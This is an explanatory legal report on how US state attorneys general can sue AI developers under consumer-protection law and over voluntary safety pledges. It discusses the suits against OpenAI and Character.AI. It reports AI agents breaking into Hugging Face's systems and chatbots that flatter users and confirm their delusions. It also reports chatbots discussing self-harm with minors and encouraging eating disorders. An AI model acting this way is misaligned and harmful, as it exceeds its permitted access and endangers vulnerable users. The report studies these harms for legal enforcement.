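# How state attorneys general can sue AI developers: consumer-protection claims and claims built on voluntary safety commitments

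## State attorneys general and the two kinds of claim

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can sue in the state's name to enforce its laws. Attorneys general have begun to sue AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models. They rely mostly on state consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under these statutes. Developers have also made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law required. Six companies signed one of these, the one-page White House accord, on 29 September 2026. It specifies no penalty and no enforcer. A state that wants to enforce a developer's safety promises can therefore try two kinds of claim, one that the company misled consumers about its product and the other that it broke a promise about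 how it would behave.

### The office and where its power comes from

All fifty states, the District of Columbia and the US territories have attorneys general. Suing companies is a small part of their job. *What Attorneys General Do*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), also lists advising state agencies, issuing formal legal opinions, handling criminal appeals and proposing legislation. The office came from England in colonial times, and *AG 101* (Tierney, 2024) stresses that it was separate from the state's executive from the beginning. Voters elect many attorneys general directly. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (Frankel, Chandler and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, gives this as one reason the offices act early on AI, because harm to consumers and threats to public safety matter at elections.

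Attorneys general draw their power to sue from several sources. The most important here is statute, because state legislatures have made them responsible for enforcing consumer-protection laws. Another is the common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case. Myers (2018), in *Common Law Powers*, takes as the leading authority a 1976 federal appeals ruling, *Shevin v. Exxon*, in which Florida's attorney general had sued major oil companies on behalf of state agencies that had not expressly consented. The court allowed the suit, reasoning that unless the legislature has taken a power away, an attorney general may typically exercise "all such authority as the public interest requires."

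Myers wrote that account for the attorneys general's association, and it leans towards a generous view of the office's powers, but it also records exceptions. Wisconsin's supreme court allows the attorney general only the powers that statutes grant, and Washington's has denied that the office has common-law powers. In Illinois, the attorney general has common-law powers that the legislature cannot remove. A claim that one attorney general can bring under general authority may therefore need a specific statute in another state.

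A state can also sue over harm to its residents at large under *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Puerto Rico had sued apple growers in Virginia, alleging that they broke federal employment law by turning away Puerto Rican farmworkers in favour of foreign ones. The trial court dismissed the case largely because it concerned only 787 temporary jobs on an island of close to three million people, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a state cannot merely lend its name to private people's claims and must assert a "quasi-sovereign" interest of its own, such as the general health and well-being, physical or economic, of its residents. Injury to an identifiable group is not enough by itself, though judges must also consider the indirect effects on everybody else. As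 a rule of thumb, the Court added, judges can consider whether the state would probably address the injury by legislation if it could.

In a case about a chatbot, *parens patriae* is more likely to be a fallback than the main basis for a state's standing. The same opinion treats a state's enforcement of its own legal code as a sovereign interest, distinct from a quasi-sovereign one. A state suing under its own consumer-protection statute should therefore not need the doctrine to establish standing. It may need the doctrine for claims beyond that statute, as Puerto Rico did when it sued under federal law.

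### A suit with no injured client

Unlike a private plaintiff, who seeks a remedy for their own injury, an attorney general can challenge a practice without being hired by a client. Myers gives an example from Alaska, where the supreme court allowed the attorney general to pursue claims for the benefit of several charities although none of them had tried to do so. In Minnesota, the attorney general could sue insurers even though the state's insurance commissioner objected.

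The difference matters most where a company's terms of service contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and usually requires customers to bring them one at a time. Such a clause can block a customer's lawsuit but does not ordinarily block the state's. The fullest recent treatment is the California Court of Appeal's *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* (2023). California's attorney general and three city attorneys had sued Uber and Lyft for classifying their drivers as independent contractors, and asked for an injunction, civil penalties and restitution, meaning money returned to the drivers. The drivers had signed arbitration agreements. Uber and Lyft tried to send only the restitution claim to arbitration, arguing that it really belonged to the drivers because they would receive the money, and that the state was merely acting on their behalf.

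The court rejected this argument. The state's lawyers drew their authority from statute, not from the drivers, and an agreement does not bind a party that never made it. The judges relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), which let a federal agency seek back pay and damages for an employee who had agreed to arbitrate. Uber and Lyft also cited a newer Supreme Court decision on employees who sue on California's behalf, but the court found it irrelevant because the plaintiff in that case had signed an arbitration agreement herself. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute on 7 October 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lyft, Inc. v. California* (2024). That was not a ruling on the merits, and courts outside California are free to disagree. Still, the reasoning does not depend on the drivers' work, so it would apply equally to the terms a user accepts before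 talking to a chatbot.

### How state consumer-protection law came to cover AI

Consumer-protection statutes are fairly new. Before the late 1960s, a cheated buyer could sue for common-law fraud, but had to prove a false statement of fact, an intent to deceive and justified reliance on the statement. Pridgen notes in *Wrecking Ball Disguised as Law Reform* that reliance was especially hard to prove because many judges thought buyers should check a seller's claims for themselves. The other protection was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was created in 1914 and has had a specific mandate against unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. Its reach was limited, critics called it weak and inefficient, and courts refused to let consumers sue under the FTC Act themselves.

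The FTC responded by recruiting the states. With the Council of State Governments, it produced a model law in 1967 and revised it in 1970. Legislatures could copy the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, ban only deceptive ones, or list thirteen forbidden practices and add a catch-all. Within a few years, Pridgen reports, every state had a consumer-protection statute of some kind, and most of the statutes tell state judges to take guidance from FTC case law. A federal decision about an unrelated product can therefore be used as authority in a state suit about software. Lawyers call these statutes "little FTC Acts" or UDAP statutes, for unfair or deceptive acts or practices.

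State consumer-protection statutes mainly prohibit deception and unfairness. Deception is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An unfair practice is unlawful because of the harm it does, even if nobody was misled, and the test for unfairness varies by state. Choices that legislatures made decades ago still affect what each statute covers. *Working Together to Protect Consumers*, the FTC's 2024 report to Congress, notes that all fifty states now have such statutes but that they sometimes differ significantly. It quotes a joint comment in which 29 attorneys general concede that some states' laws "do not reach certain deceptive or unfair conduct." In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court severely limited the FTC's ability to recover money for defrauded consumers, which makes the states' suits more important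 than they were originally designed to be.

These statutes did not have to mention AI to cover it, because they regulate what a business does to consumers, whatever it sells. *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* (Frazier, 2025) calls them "technology agnostic." The standard example is the settlement Texas reached in September 2024 with Pieces, a company whose AI product summarised patient records for medical staff in at least four large Texas hospitals. The attorney general alleged that the product was much less accurate than Pieces advertised. Texas compared the advertised figure with what it believed the product could do, as it might for a car's fuel economy, and did not need a theory of machine learning to make the allegation. Pieces agreed to update its accuracy figures and to make sure that hospital staff knew the product's limits.

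Because Pieces settled, no judge ruled on whether Texas was right. Attorneys general in California, Massachusetts and Connecticut have published advisories saying that existing law applies to AI, but these are also enforcers' interpretations of the law. Frazier prefers enforcing existing statutes to writing new AI rules, but concedes that many attorney general offices lack the technical staff to keep up with the products they police.

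### From first complaint to lawsuit

Cases usually begin with public complaints or a news story. In August 2025, after investigative reporting on how chatbots behaved with children, 44 attorneys general wrote jointly to the heads of Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies (NAAG, 2025). A second letter that December, with 42 signatures, demanded safety testing and warnings from 13 companies (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*). Such letters don't compel companies to do anything, but a company that has been warned will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

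An attorney general can order a party to hand over documents or testimony before filing any suit. The order is called a civil investigative demand or, in some states, a subpoena. A private plaintiff normally has to file a complaint and survive the first attempts to dismiss it before seeing a defendant's internal documents, while an attorney general can read them first and then decide whether there is a case. In August 2025, Texas issued civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users talk to chatbot characters. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) says the investigation concerned whether the companies had misleadingly marketed their chatbots as mental health tools. The demands covered data collection, AI training methods and safeguards for minors, according to PPC Land's *Texas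 launches investigations into Character.AI and Meta for children's privacy*.

States often investigate together. In a multistate group, several attorneys general share the work and the documents and usually negotiate as one, though each state keeps its own claims under its own statute. People sometimes call this a "NAAG" case, after the National Association of Attorneys General, but Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*, by former state lawyers, explains that the association is a forum and does not bring the case. On 12 June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena from New York's attorney general on behalf of such a group. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) cites a source who said that the states wanted records on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, minors and seniors, and internal company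 policies. OpenAI said that it took the concerns seriously and would respond constructively. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no answer, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). Such silence is common at this stage, so outsiders tend to learn the scope of an inquiry from leaks or from the company.

A state that joins a group can still act alone. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general has served OpenAI with a separate investigative subpoena about cybersecurity risks, partly because the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

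After the company hands over documents, it negotiates with the attorney general. Many inquiries end at this stage, either because the state drops the matter or because the two sides settle. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company signs a promise to change its conduct, usually without admitting fault. A consent judgment contains similar promises, but a judge enters it as a court order, so a company that breaks it can be punished for contempt. Frankel and colleagues warn their clients that a multistate settlement may require a company to change its practices nationwide, even in states whose laws wouldn't have required it. If the talks fail, the attorney general files suit, with a complaint based mainly on material from the investigation.

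### One company, two statements

Suppose a developer writes on its sign-up page that its chatbot is safe for teenagers. In the same month, it signs a public pledge to hire an outside auditor to check its safety testing. A year later, an attorney general reads the company's internal files and concludes that neither statement was true.

The complaint about the sign-up page would be easy to draft. It would allege that the company told parents in this state that the chatbot was safe for teenagers, although its own tests had shown the chatbot discussing methods of self-harm with users who gave their age as fifteen. It would also allege that parents relied on the page when they let their children open accounts, and would have acted differently had they known about the tests. These allegations all concern the product, its users and what the company knew at the time. Kentucky has made broadly similar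 allegations against Character.AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state alleges that the company presented its service as safe and age-appropriate for minors and failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children that the bots were real. In a state whose statute covers unfairness, the attorney general could add that exposing teenagers to such conversations was unlawful whatever the sign-up page said.

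The state can allege that the company promised to hire an outside auditor and never did, and the company may well admit it. If the state treats the pledge as a binding promise, it has to say to whom the company made it and what gives the state a right to enforce it. If it treats the pledge as a deception, it has to identify consumers who were likely to be misled, and few parents choosing a chatbot will have read a document about audits. The pledge may also have been sincere when the company signed it and lapsed later, when the budget shrank or the staff changed, whereas "safe for teenagers" was false on the day the company published it. The pledge may not set a deadline or say who counts as an outsider. Harm is also hard to show, because the audit might have found nothing.

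An investigative demand could produce some of the missing evidence. An email from the week of the signing in which an executive wrote that the company did not intend to pay for an auditor would show that the pledge was false from the start, though not that any parent had heard of it.

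## What a state must prove under consumer-protection law

A state alleging deception generally has to prove that a company, in the course of trade, said or omitted something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers decide. Evidence of intent, such as an internal email, would be central to a common-law fraud case, but under most consumer-protection statutes the state could win without it, because the main issue is what consumers were likely to believe. Unfairness has a separate test, based on harm. State courts take much of the detail of both tests from two letters that the FTC sent to Congress, one on unfairness in 1980 and one on deception in 1983.

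### Deception, element by element

In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) condensed decades of its decisions into a short definition of deception, over the dissent of two commissioners. The statement does not bind state courts, but many follow it. Florida's supreme court used almost the same definition in *PNR, Inc. v. Beacon Property Management* (2003), and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on that case.

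The conduct must take place in trade or commerce. Florida's legislature defined the phrase to include advertising, offering or providing any good or service, so a chatbot's sign-up page is covered.

A representation can be express or implied, and the FTC judges it by the overall impression it leaves. The label on Listerine mouthwash put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly above a line mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the label as a whole implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. By the same reasoning, a sign-up page that shows a twelve-year-old doing homework above the words "built with safety in mind" could imply that the chatbot is suitable for twelve-year-olds, even though no sentence on the page makes that claim. Small print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. A routine disclaimer may not correct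 the impression either. A warning under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes is about accuracy, so it would do little to change a parent's belief that the chatbot is safe.

The state does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled, only that people were likely to be. If the alleged message is only implied, though, the state may need evidence of how consumers understood it, such as a survey, expert opinion or consumer testimony. The FTC once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska because the agency's own lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Florida may well need such evidence for its allegation that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotive language falsely represents it as having human characteristics.

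A company is not liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's stock example is a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, so the standard protects teenagers more than software engineers reading technical documentation. Arizona's courts, following the state appeals ruling in *Madsen v. Western American Mortgage*, go further and ask whether the advertisement would mislead the least sophisticated reader.

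Materiality is often the easiest element for a state to prove in a safety case. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety, although the company can offer evidence to the contrary. Without a presumption, the state can use a consumer survey or testimony, or show that the product costs more than a comparable one without the advertised feature. A claim can also be material if it affects what consumers do after a purchase. In a complaint against Volkswagen, the FTC objected to inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which customers would normally read after buying the car. A false statement about a chatbot's safeguards could therefore be material if it led parents to stop checking their children's conversations, even if they would have allowed the account anyway.

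Express claims get the presumption because a business that pays to advertise a feature presumably believes consumers care about it. That inference is weaker for a document that a company signed for officials. A developer could therefore argue that its pledge to hire an auditor deserves no presumption. The state would reply that the pledge concerned safety, and that the subject alone is enough for the presumption to apply.

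### What the state can usually leave out

A state attorney general suing under a consumer-protection statute usually does not have to prove that anyone relied on the deception, as a plaintiff must in common-law fraud, or that any particular person lost anything. Under Arizona's statute, *44-1522. Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions*, a deceptive act is unlawful "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". Florida's definition requires that the deception be "to the consumer's detriment", but under the FTC's 1983 letter, that phrase adds no requirement beyond materiality, because injury is likely if consumers would probably have chosen differently without the deception.

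State rules on intent vary more. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compared all fifty states in *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018), a report arguing for stronger statutes. It found that most states did not require their attorney general to prove intent or knowledge, but that Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming did in all or many cases. Minnesota and North Dakota required only an intent that others rely on the deceptive statement, which is easy to infer from an advertisement. New Mexico's statute required knowledge, but the state's supreme court accepted proof that the company should have known. Legislatures have changed some of these statutes since 2018. Colorado, for example, now accepts recklessness as well as knowledge.

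Even where a state doesn't have to prove intent to establish a violation, intent can affect the penalty. Florida can collect up to $10,000 per violation only if the company acted wilfully, which the statute defines to include cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

The standard of proof for a consumer-protection claim can also differ from the standard for fraud. In Virginia, fraud requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities usual in civil cases, according to *Virginia Consumer Protection Act Not Limited to Fraud*, a post on the law-firm blog Virginia Business Litigation Lawyer. The post also reports that the state's supreme court held that the consumer-protection statute reaches "considerably beyond fraud."

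### Puffery and claims that a state can check

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. The FTC generally does not pursue it, and gives similar latitude to honest opinions when consumers understand whose opinions they are. Whether a statement is puffery or a factual claim depends roughly on whether anyone could check it and whether consumers would expect it to be true. AI developers' safety statements range from puffery to factual claims, and five examples show where a state's case becomes easier.

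The sentence "We care about safety" describes an attitude, as does OpenAI's statement, quoted in Florida's complaint, that safety is "core to our mission". An opinion is actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, so a state could in theory win by proving that the company did not care about safety. The usual evidence is internal messages in which executives chose an earlier release over more testing, but these would more likely show that they cared about safety and other things as well. A claim based only on "We care about safety" would probably fail.

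Superlatives are traditionally puffery, but "our safest model yet" compares a model with its predecessors on safety, which developers measure. If the company's own tests had found that the new model gave dangerous advice more often than the old one, the claim would be hard to dismiss as puffery. Whether a phrase counts as puffery also depends on the claims around it. The FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the advertisement made other grossly exaggerated claims that would lead buyers to take the phrase more seriously. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Nobody would take that literally on its own, but consumers might give it more weight in a campaign that also encouraged them to use ChatGPT for decisions about their health.

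A company that calls its product "safe for teenagers" is describing the product and who can use it. A reasonable parent would take the phrase to mean that the company knows of no serious danger that teenagers commonly encounter. The company will argue, correctly, that nobody reads it as a guarantee against every bad answer. The dispute is then about how often such dangers arise and how serious they are, and the company's own test records are the natural evidence.

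A statement such as "We test every model for self-harm risks before release" is a claim about the company's conduct, and records should show whether it is true. A claim that uses a word like "adequate" is harder to prove false. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, but OpenAI can point to the tests it ran, and whether they were adequate is a matter of judgement. The state can reply that the FTC generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact, on the ground that consumers are entitled to rely on experts. It would have a strong argument that a developer is an expert on the safety of its own model.

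A stated test result, such as "the model refused 98% of requests for self-harm instructions," is the easiest kind of claim to challenge if it is wrong. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 reported failures of AI and similar systems and treated overstated capabilities as a separate category. They argue that claims about whether a system works are often easier to measure than other alleged harms, and Texas's complaint about Pieces's accuracy figures shows why that ease of measurement appeals to an enforcer. A true figure can also mislead. If the company tested only single questions and knew that the model became less reliable in long conversations, a parent reading "98%" would overestimate how reliably it would refuse a lonely teenager who talked with it at length.

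A company also takes a legal risk when it publishes a number it hasn't properly tested, because the FTC takes an objective claim to imply that the advertiser has reasonable grounds for it. A company that published the 98% figure without a proper test would deceive consumers even if the figure later proved correct. In *Compliance in the wild west*, Taylor, Friedman and Waltz (2026) advise companies to substantiate claims about AI performance before making them. The doctrine gives developers some reason to prefer vague language, even though the law is meant to improve the information consumers get.

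The FTC is also more reluctant to sue over inexpensive, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who depends on repeat business has little reason to lie. That reasoning does not extend to claims about a chatbot's safety, because a user who can quickly tell whether it writes a decent letter still cannot tell how it would respond to someone who is suicidal.

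### When silence about a known risk is deceptive

An omission is deceptive when consumers need the missing information to avoid being misled by a statement, a sales practice or an expectation that the product itself creates. A company has no general duty to tell consumers everything they might like to know.

The simplest case is a half-truth. For example, a developer might truthfully announce that it designed its chatbot with child psychologists but omit their finding that the chatbot encouraged disordered eating. The announcement would lead parents to expect that the psychologists were satisfied with the chatbot.

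A company can also deceive without saying anything about safety. The FTC treats an offer to sell a product as an implied statement that the product is fit for its purpose. It alleged in a complaint against Ford that the company had failed to tell buyers about a widespread engine defect that was expensive to repair. Suppose a developer markets a chatbot as a companion for lonely people and knows from its own tests that long conversations strengthen some users' delusions. Its silence about those results can mislead even if its advertisements never call the chatbot safe, because people would expect a product sold for that purpose to be fit for it.

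The theory works less well for the severe risks covered by safety frameworks, which set out how developers test for and limit those risks. For example, a general-purpose model may be able to help a skilled attacker break into a power company's network. The developer may know this and not disclose it, but someone who uses the model to plan meals has no particular expectation about it and would probably make the same choice if told. Even though the risk is real, it is hard to say that the developer's silence deceived that consumer.

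A company's knowledge matters more for omissions than for false statements. The FTC presumes that omitted information was material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it. Arizona's statute requires that the company left out a material fact "with intent that others rely" on the omission. The internal test results that an attorney general can obtain with an investigative demand are therefore especially valuable in omission cases.

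Developers may answer that they disclosed the risk in a technical report published alongside the model. The FTC considers, among other factors, whether the missing information was available elsewhere. But it also holds that accurate labelling does not necessarily correct a deceptive advertisement, and few parents will look for a warning in a report written for researchers. Publishing the report would be a better defence if the claim concerned business customers who were expected to read it.

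A company's failure to disclose information may be unfair even if it misleads nobody. When the FTC required sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of performance, it based the general duty on unfairness, because buyers had no common measure and so could not protect themselves by shopping around. A state could make a similar argument about chatbot safety, which consumers have no easy way to compare.

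### The federal unfairness test and the older one

The FTC first listed its criteria for unfairness in 1964, in a rule about cigarette advertising. It asked whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the criteria with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co.* (1972), and many state courts adopted them. In the 1970s, the agency used the public-policy criterion so freely that Congress objected. The FTC later acknowledged that it had misused its authority.

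In a letter, the FTC (1980) narrowed its test for unfairness by making consumer injury the main criterion. It added that it had never relied on unethical or unscrupulous conduct as an independent ground for unfairness and would not do so in future. Congress wrote the new test into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

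Substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety also count. A small harm to many people can be enough, as can a significant risk of concrete harm to a few. Emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, which could be an obstacle in chatbot cases where the user became distressed or dependent but suffered no physical or financial harm. Whether an injury is avoidable depends on what people can realistically do. The FTC accepted that most people can't afford to hire experts to test products in advance, even though doing so could in some sense let them avoid almost any injury. When weighing benefits, the FTC also counts the wider burdens of a remedy, including reduced incentives to innovate, and AI developers are likely to rely on that point.

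Some states, such as North Carolina, keep the older criteria. There, an attorney general need only show that a practice is unethical and harmful, and does not have to prove that users could not have protected themselves. Sawchak (2012) complains that North Carolina courts usually cannot explain why a practice does or does not meet these criteria, which makes outcomes hard to predict, and proposes that they add the federal avoidability requirement. The vagueness helps an attorney general resist an early dismissal, but it leaves a sceptical judge equally free to find that nothing unscrupulous happened. Florida's complaint pleads both versions, alleging that ChatGPT causes substantial, unavoidable and unjustified injury and that OpenAI's practices are immoral and unscrupulous.

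### Applying the test to sycophancy and missing age checks

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In December 2025, attorneys general wrote to AI companies objecting to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked the companies to reduce them, according to Taylor and colleagues. Suppose a state sued over sycophancy as an unfair design choice, without relying on any advertisement.

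The state would first have to connect the design to a substantial injury. Flattery that persuades a user to stop taking prescribed medication creates a health risk, but wasted time is too trivial. The state would then argue that users could not avoid the injury, since a person whose false belief the chatbot keeps confirming would have trouble noticing the problem. The 1980 letter supports this argument because it allows the FTC to act against sellers who take advantage of an obstacle to free choice, such as by promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. But the letter also describes "undue influence" as hard to define and limits such cases to conduct resembling coercion. The developer could add that users can switch to another chatbot or tell this one to be blunt.

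The hardest part for the state is showing that the chatbot's benefits to consumers don't outweigh the harm. Many users prefer a warm and encouraging chatbot, and some agreeableness is useful, so a broad attack on the chatbot's manner would probably lose. The state would do better with a narrow comparison between two versions of the same model. Suppose the company had tested both, found that one confirmed users' delusions much more often, and released that one because people used it for longer. The state could then identify an avoidable increase in harm and ask what consumers got in return.

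Missing age checks fit the federal test better. In 1973 the FTC settled a case against Philip Morris, which had distributed free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get them. The agency later cited the case as an example of unfairness based on a safety risk. A chatbot that discusses self-harm with anyone who opens it presents a similar problem, because the product may be acceptable for adults but the way it is distributed puts it in front of children. A ten-year-old cannot reasonably be expected to avoid the harm. A parent might prevent it by blocking the service, but only after learning that the child uses it and what it says.

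The company's best argument is again the burden on users. Strict age checks require adults to hand over identity documents or face scans, and they shut out some people who can provide neither. A court might accept this as a reason not to require the strictest check and still find that having no check was unfair. The state's case would be stronger if it could point to a less burdensome precaution, such as treating an account as a child's whenever the user mentions being in primary school.

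### Three statutes compared

An attorney general can bring these unfairness claims only where the state's statute allows them. In 2018 the National Consumer Law Center counted six states whose statutes had no general ban on unfair or unconscionable practices: Colorado, Delaware, Minnesota, Nevada, South Dakota and Virginia. That list is now partly out of date, as states have tended to widen their statutes. Colorado has added unfair practices to its statute. New York's main consumer-protection provision covered only deception until an amendment adding unfair and abusive practices took effect on 17 February 2026. WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026) describes the amendment as the first update to that law in 45 years and notes that only the attorney general can use the new grounds.

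Much can depend on a few words in a statute, as three examples show: the Florida Senate's *501.204 Unlawful acts and practices* (2025), the Arizona provision quoted above, and the Virginia General Assembly's list of prohibited practices.

| | Florida | Arizona | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | "unconscionable acts or practices, and unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | "any deception, deceptive or unfair act or practice", as well as fraud, false promises and misrepresentation | specific listed practices, then "any other deception, fraud, false pretense, false promise, or misrepresentation" |
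| Link to business | "in the conduct of any trade or commerce" | "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise" | "in connection with a consumer transaction" |
| Unfairness without deception | covered | covered | not covered by the general clause |

Florida's statute is the broadest of the three. It also prohibits unconscionable conduct, which Florida's courts find where one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Florida judges must give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations, but only as they stood on 1 July 2017. They need not give that weight to anything the FTC has decided about AI chatbots since then, although they may still find it persuasive. Arizona's courts "may" use federal interpretations as a guide, with no cut-off date.

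The Arizona Legislature's *§44-1522 Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions* (2005) prohibited a "deceptive act or practice" but did not mention unfair ones. The legislature later added the words "or unfair". Without them, the state could have challenged missing age checks only if it found a related misleading statement.

The general clause in Virginia's statute covers only false or misleading conduct, so the attorney general would need to find a representation that misled consumers. For example, a company's terms of service might bar children under 13 and give parents the impression that the company enforces the limit. If the company does not check ages, those terms could support a claim, but the state would have to prove what they conveyed, and the company could defeat the claim by openly admitting that it does not check. In Florida or Arizona, that admission would not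 by itself defeat an unfairness claim.

Exemptions in a consumer-protection statute can block a state's claim. Courts in Michigan and Rhode Island have read an exemption for conduct authorised by a regulator so broadly that, according to the National Consumer Law Center, their states' statutes cover almost no consumer transactions. If either state began to license or closely regulate AI developers, a developer could argue that the new regulation exempted it from the consumer-protection statute.

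### Free products, other audiences and people who never used the product

Many people use chatbots without paying, and a statute written for sales may not clearly cover them. This is a small problem in Florida, where trade or commerce includes providing a service "by sale, rental, or otherwise." Florida also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI takes "valuable consumer data" in exchange for the service. Arizona might need that argument, because the Arizona Legislature's *44-1521. Definitions* limits a sale to a transaction "for any consideration", meaning that each side gives something of value. A user who lets a company train its models on private conversations arguably gives something of value. Arizona could also rely on the statute's definition of "advertisement", which includes an attempt to induce someone to enter into "any obligation", because accepting terms of service creates obligations.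 A free version that encourages users to buy a subscription is even easier to treat as an advertisement.

State consumer-protection statutes commonly differ on whether they cover only transactions for personal, family or household purposes, according to *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*. Under a statute with that limit, a state may be unable to sue over a false safety claim made to a company buying chatbots for its staff. WilmerHale reports that New York's governor and legislature agreed to preserve earlier rulings that the conduct must be "consumer-oriented."

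Developers also make safety statements to investors, legislators and foreign governments. A false statement to any of them may break another law, but it is not necessarily consumer deception. The FTC's (2016) policy statement on deceptive advertising covers only commercial speech. To decide what counts as commercial, the FTC uses factors from a 1988 case about the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, including whether the message refers to a particular product and describes its qualities. Testimony to a Senate committee about the long-term dangers of AI would meet few of those factors. The audience can also make deception harder to prove, because the FTC judges a statement directed at experts by what an expert would understand.

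The state can get around this by showing that the company made the same statement to consumers. If a company tells investors that an outside laboratory tests every model and repeats the claim on its product page, the attorney general can sue over the product page. A news report of the investor call is weaker evidence, since a journalist chose to repeat the claim. But Arizona's definition of an advertisement includes attempts to induce a purchase "directly or indirectly", which may cover a statement that a company gave reporters to attract customers.

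These statutes are hardest to apply when the injured person never used the product. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan an attack and injures a stranger. She read no advertisement, so nobody deceived her. The state can still sue on the ground that the company misled its users about the product's safeguards, and her injury would be evidence that the safeguards failed. But the state would have to show that the truth would have mattered to users, and weak safeguards are unlikely to have deterred a user who wanted help with an attack.

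An unfairness claim looks more promising, since a bystander cannot avoid the harm. However, the federal test refers to injury to consumers, and a bystander is not obviously a consumer of the chatbot. In its 1980 letter, the FTC counts the burdens a remedy places on society in general against the state, but defines injury in terms of consumers. States that keep the older criteria have more options, because they can argue that releasing a product known to endanger the public is unscrupulous or offends public policy.

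Florida's statute poses a more direct obstacle because it does not apply to "a claim for personal injury or death" (Florida Senate, *501.212 Application*, 2026). The attorney general can answer that a request for penalties and an injunction is not such a claim, even when the supporting facts include a death. That answer is weaker for damages, which the complaint also requests under the statute. Florida has also pleaded negligence and public nuisance, which do not require showing that the injured person was a consumer.

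## The consumer-protection suits filed against AI developers

By the end of November 2026, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, and Kentucky had sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. All the states accuse the developer of misleading people about safety, and most focus on children. Their other claims vary. Arizona sues only under its consumer-protection statute, whereas Florida adds six counts under other laws, which may cover injuries that its consumer statute does not.

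### The 2025 letters and Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Many of the states' claims first appeared in the two joint letters of 2025. In August, 44 attorneys general objected to chatbots that held sexualised conversations with minors, made eating disorders seem normal and encouraged violence and drug use, according to Bloomberg Law. In the December letter, which was about sycophancy, 42 attorneys general warned the companies of possible civil and criminal liability. On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about sexually explicit material that people had made with its chatbot, Grok, without the consent of those depicted. California had opened an investigation into that material on 14 January, and the Arizona Attorney General's Office announced its own investigation of Grok the next day.

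In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over a chatbot when it brought a case against Character Technologies under state consumer-protection, privacy and related laws. Kentucky alleges that the company deliberately made its chatbots simulate friendship, empathy and trust, and that minors could easily get around the service's age checks and content filters. The complaint describes the suicides of two users, aged 14 and 13. It alleges that one of them said more than 50 times that she intended to commit suicide, and that the company neither notified her parents nor tried to connect her with help.

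That allegation concerns the design of the service, and Kentucky could prove it without identifying a false statement. Other allegations concern what the company told people. It allegedly claimed that the service was safe for minors and allowed labels such as "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" on some of its chatbots. A court can easily check whether those labels are true. The company may answer that its users create many of the characters, so the labels are not its own statements.

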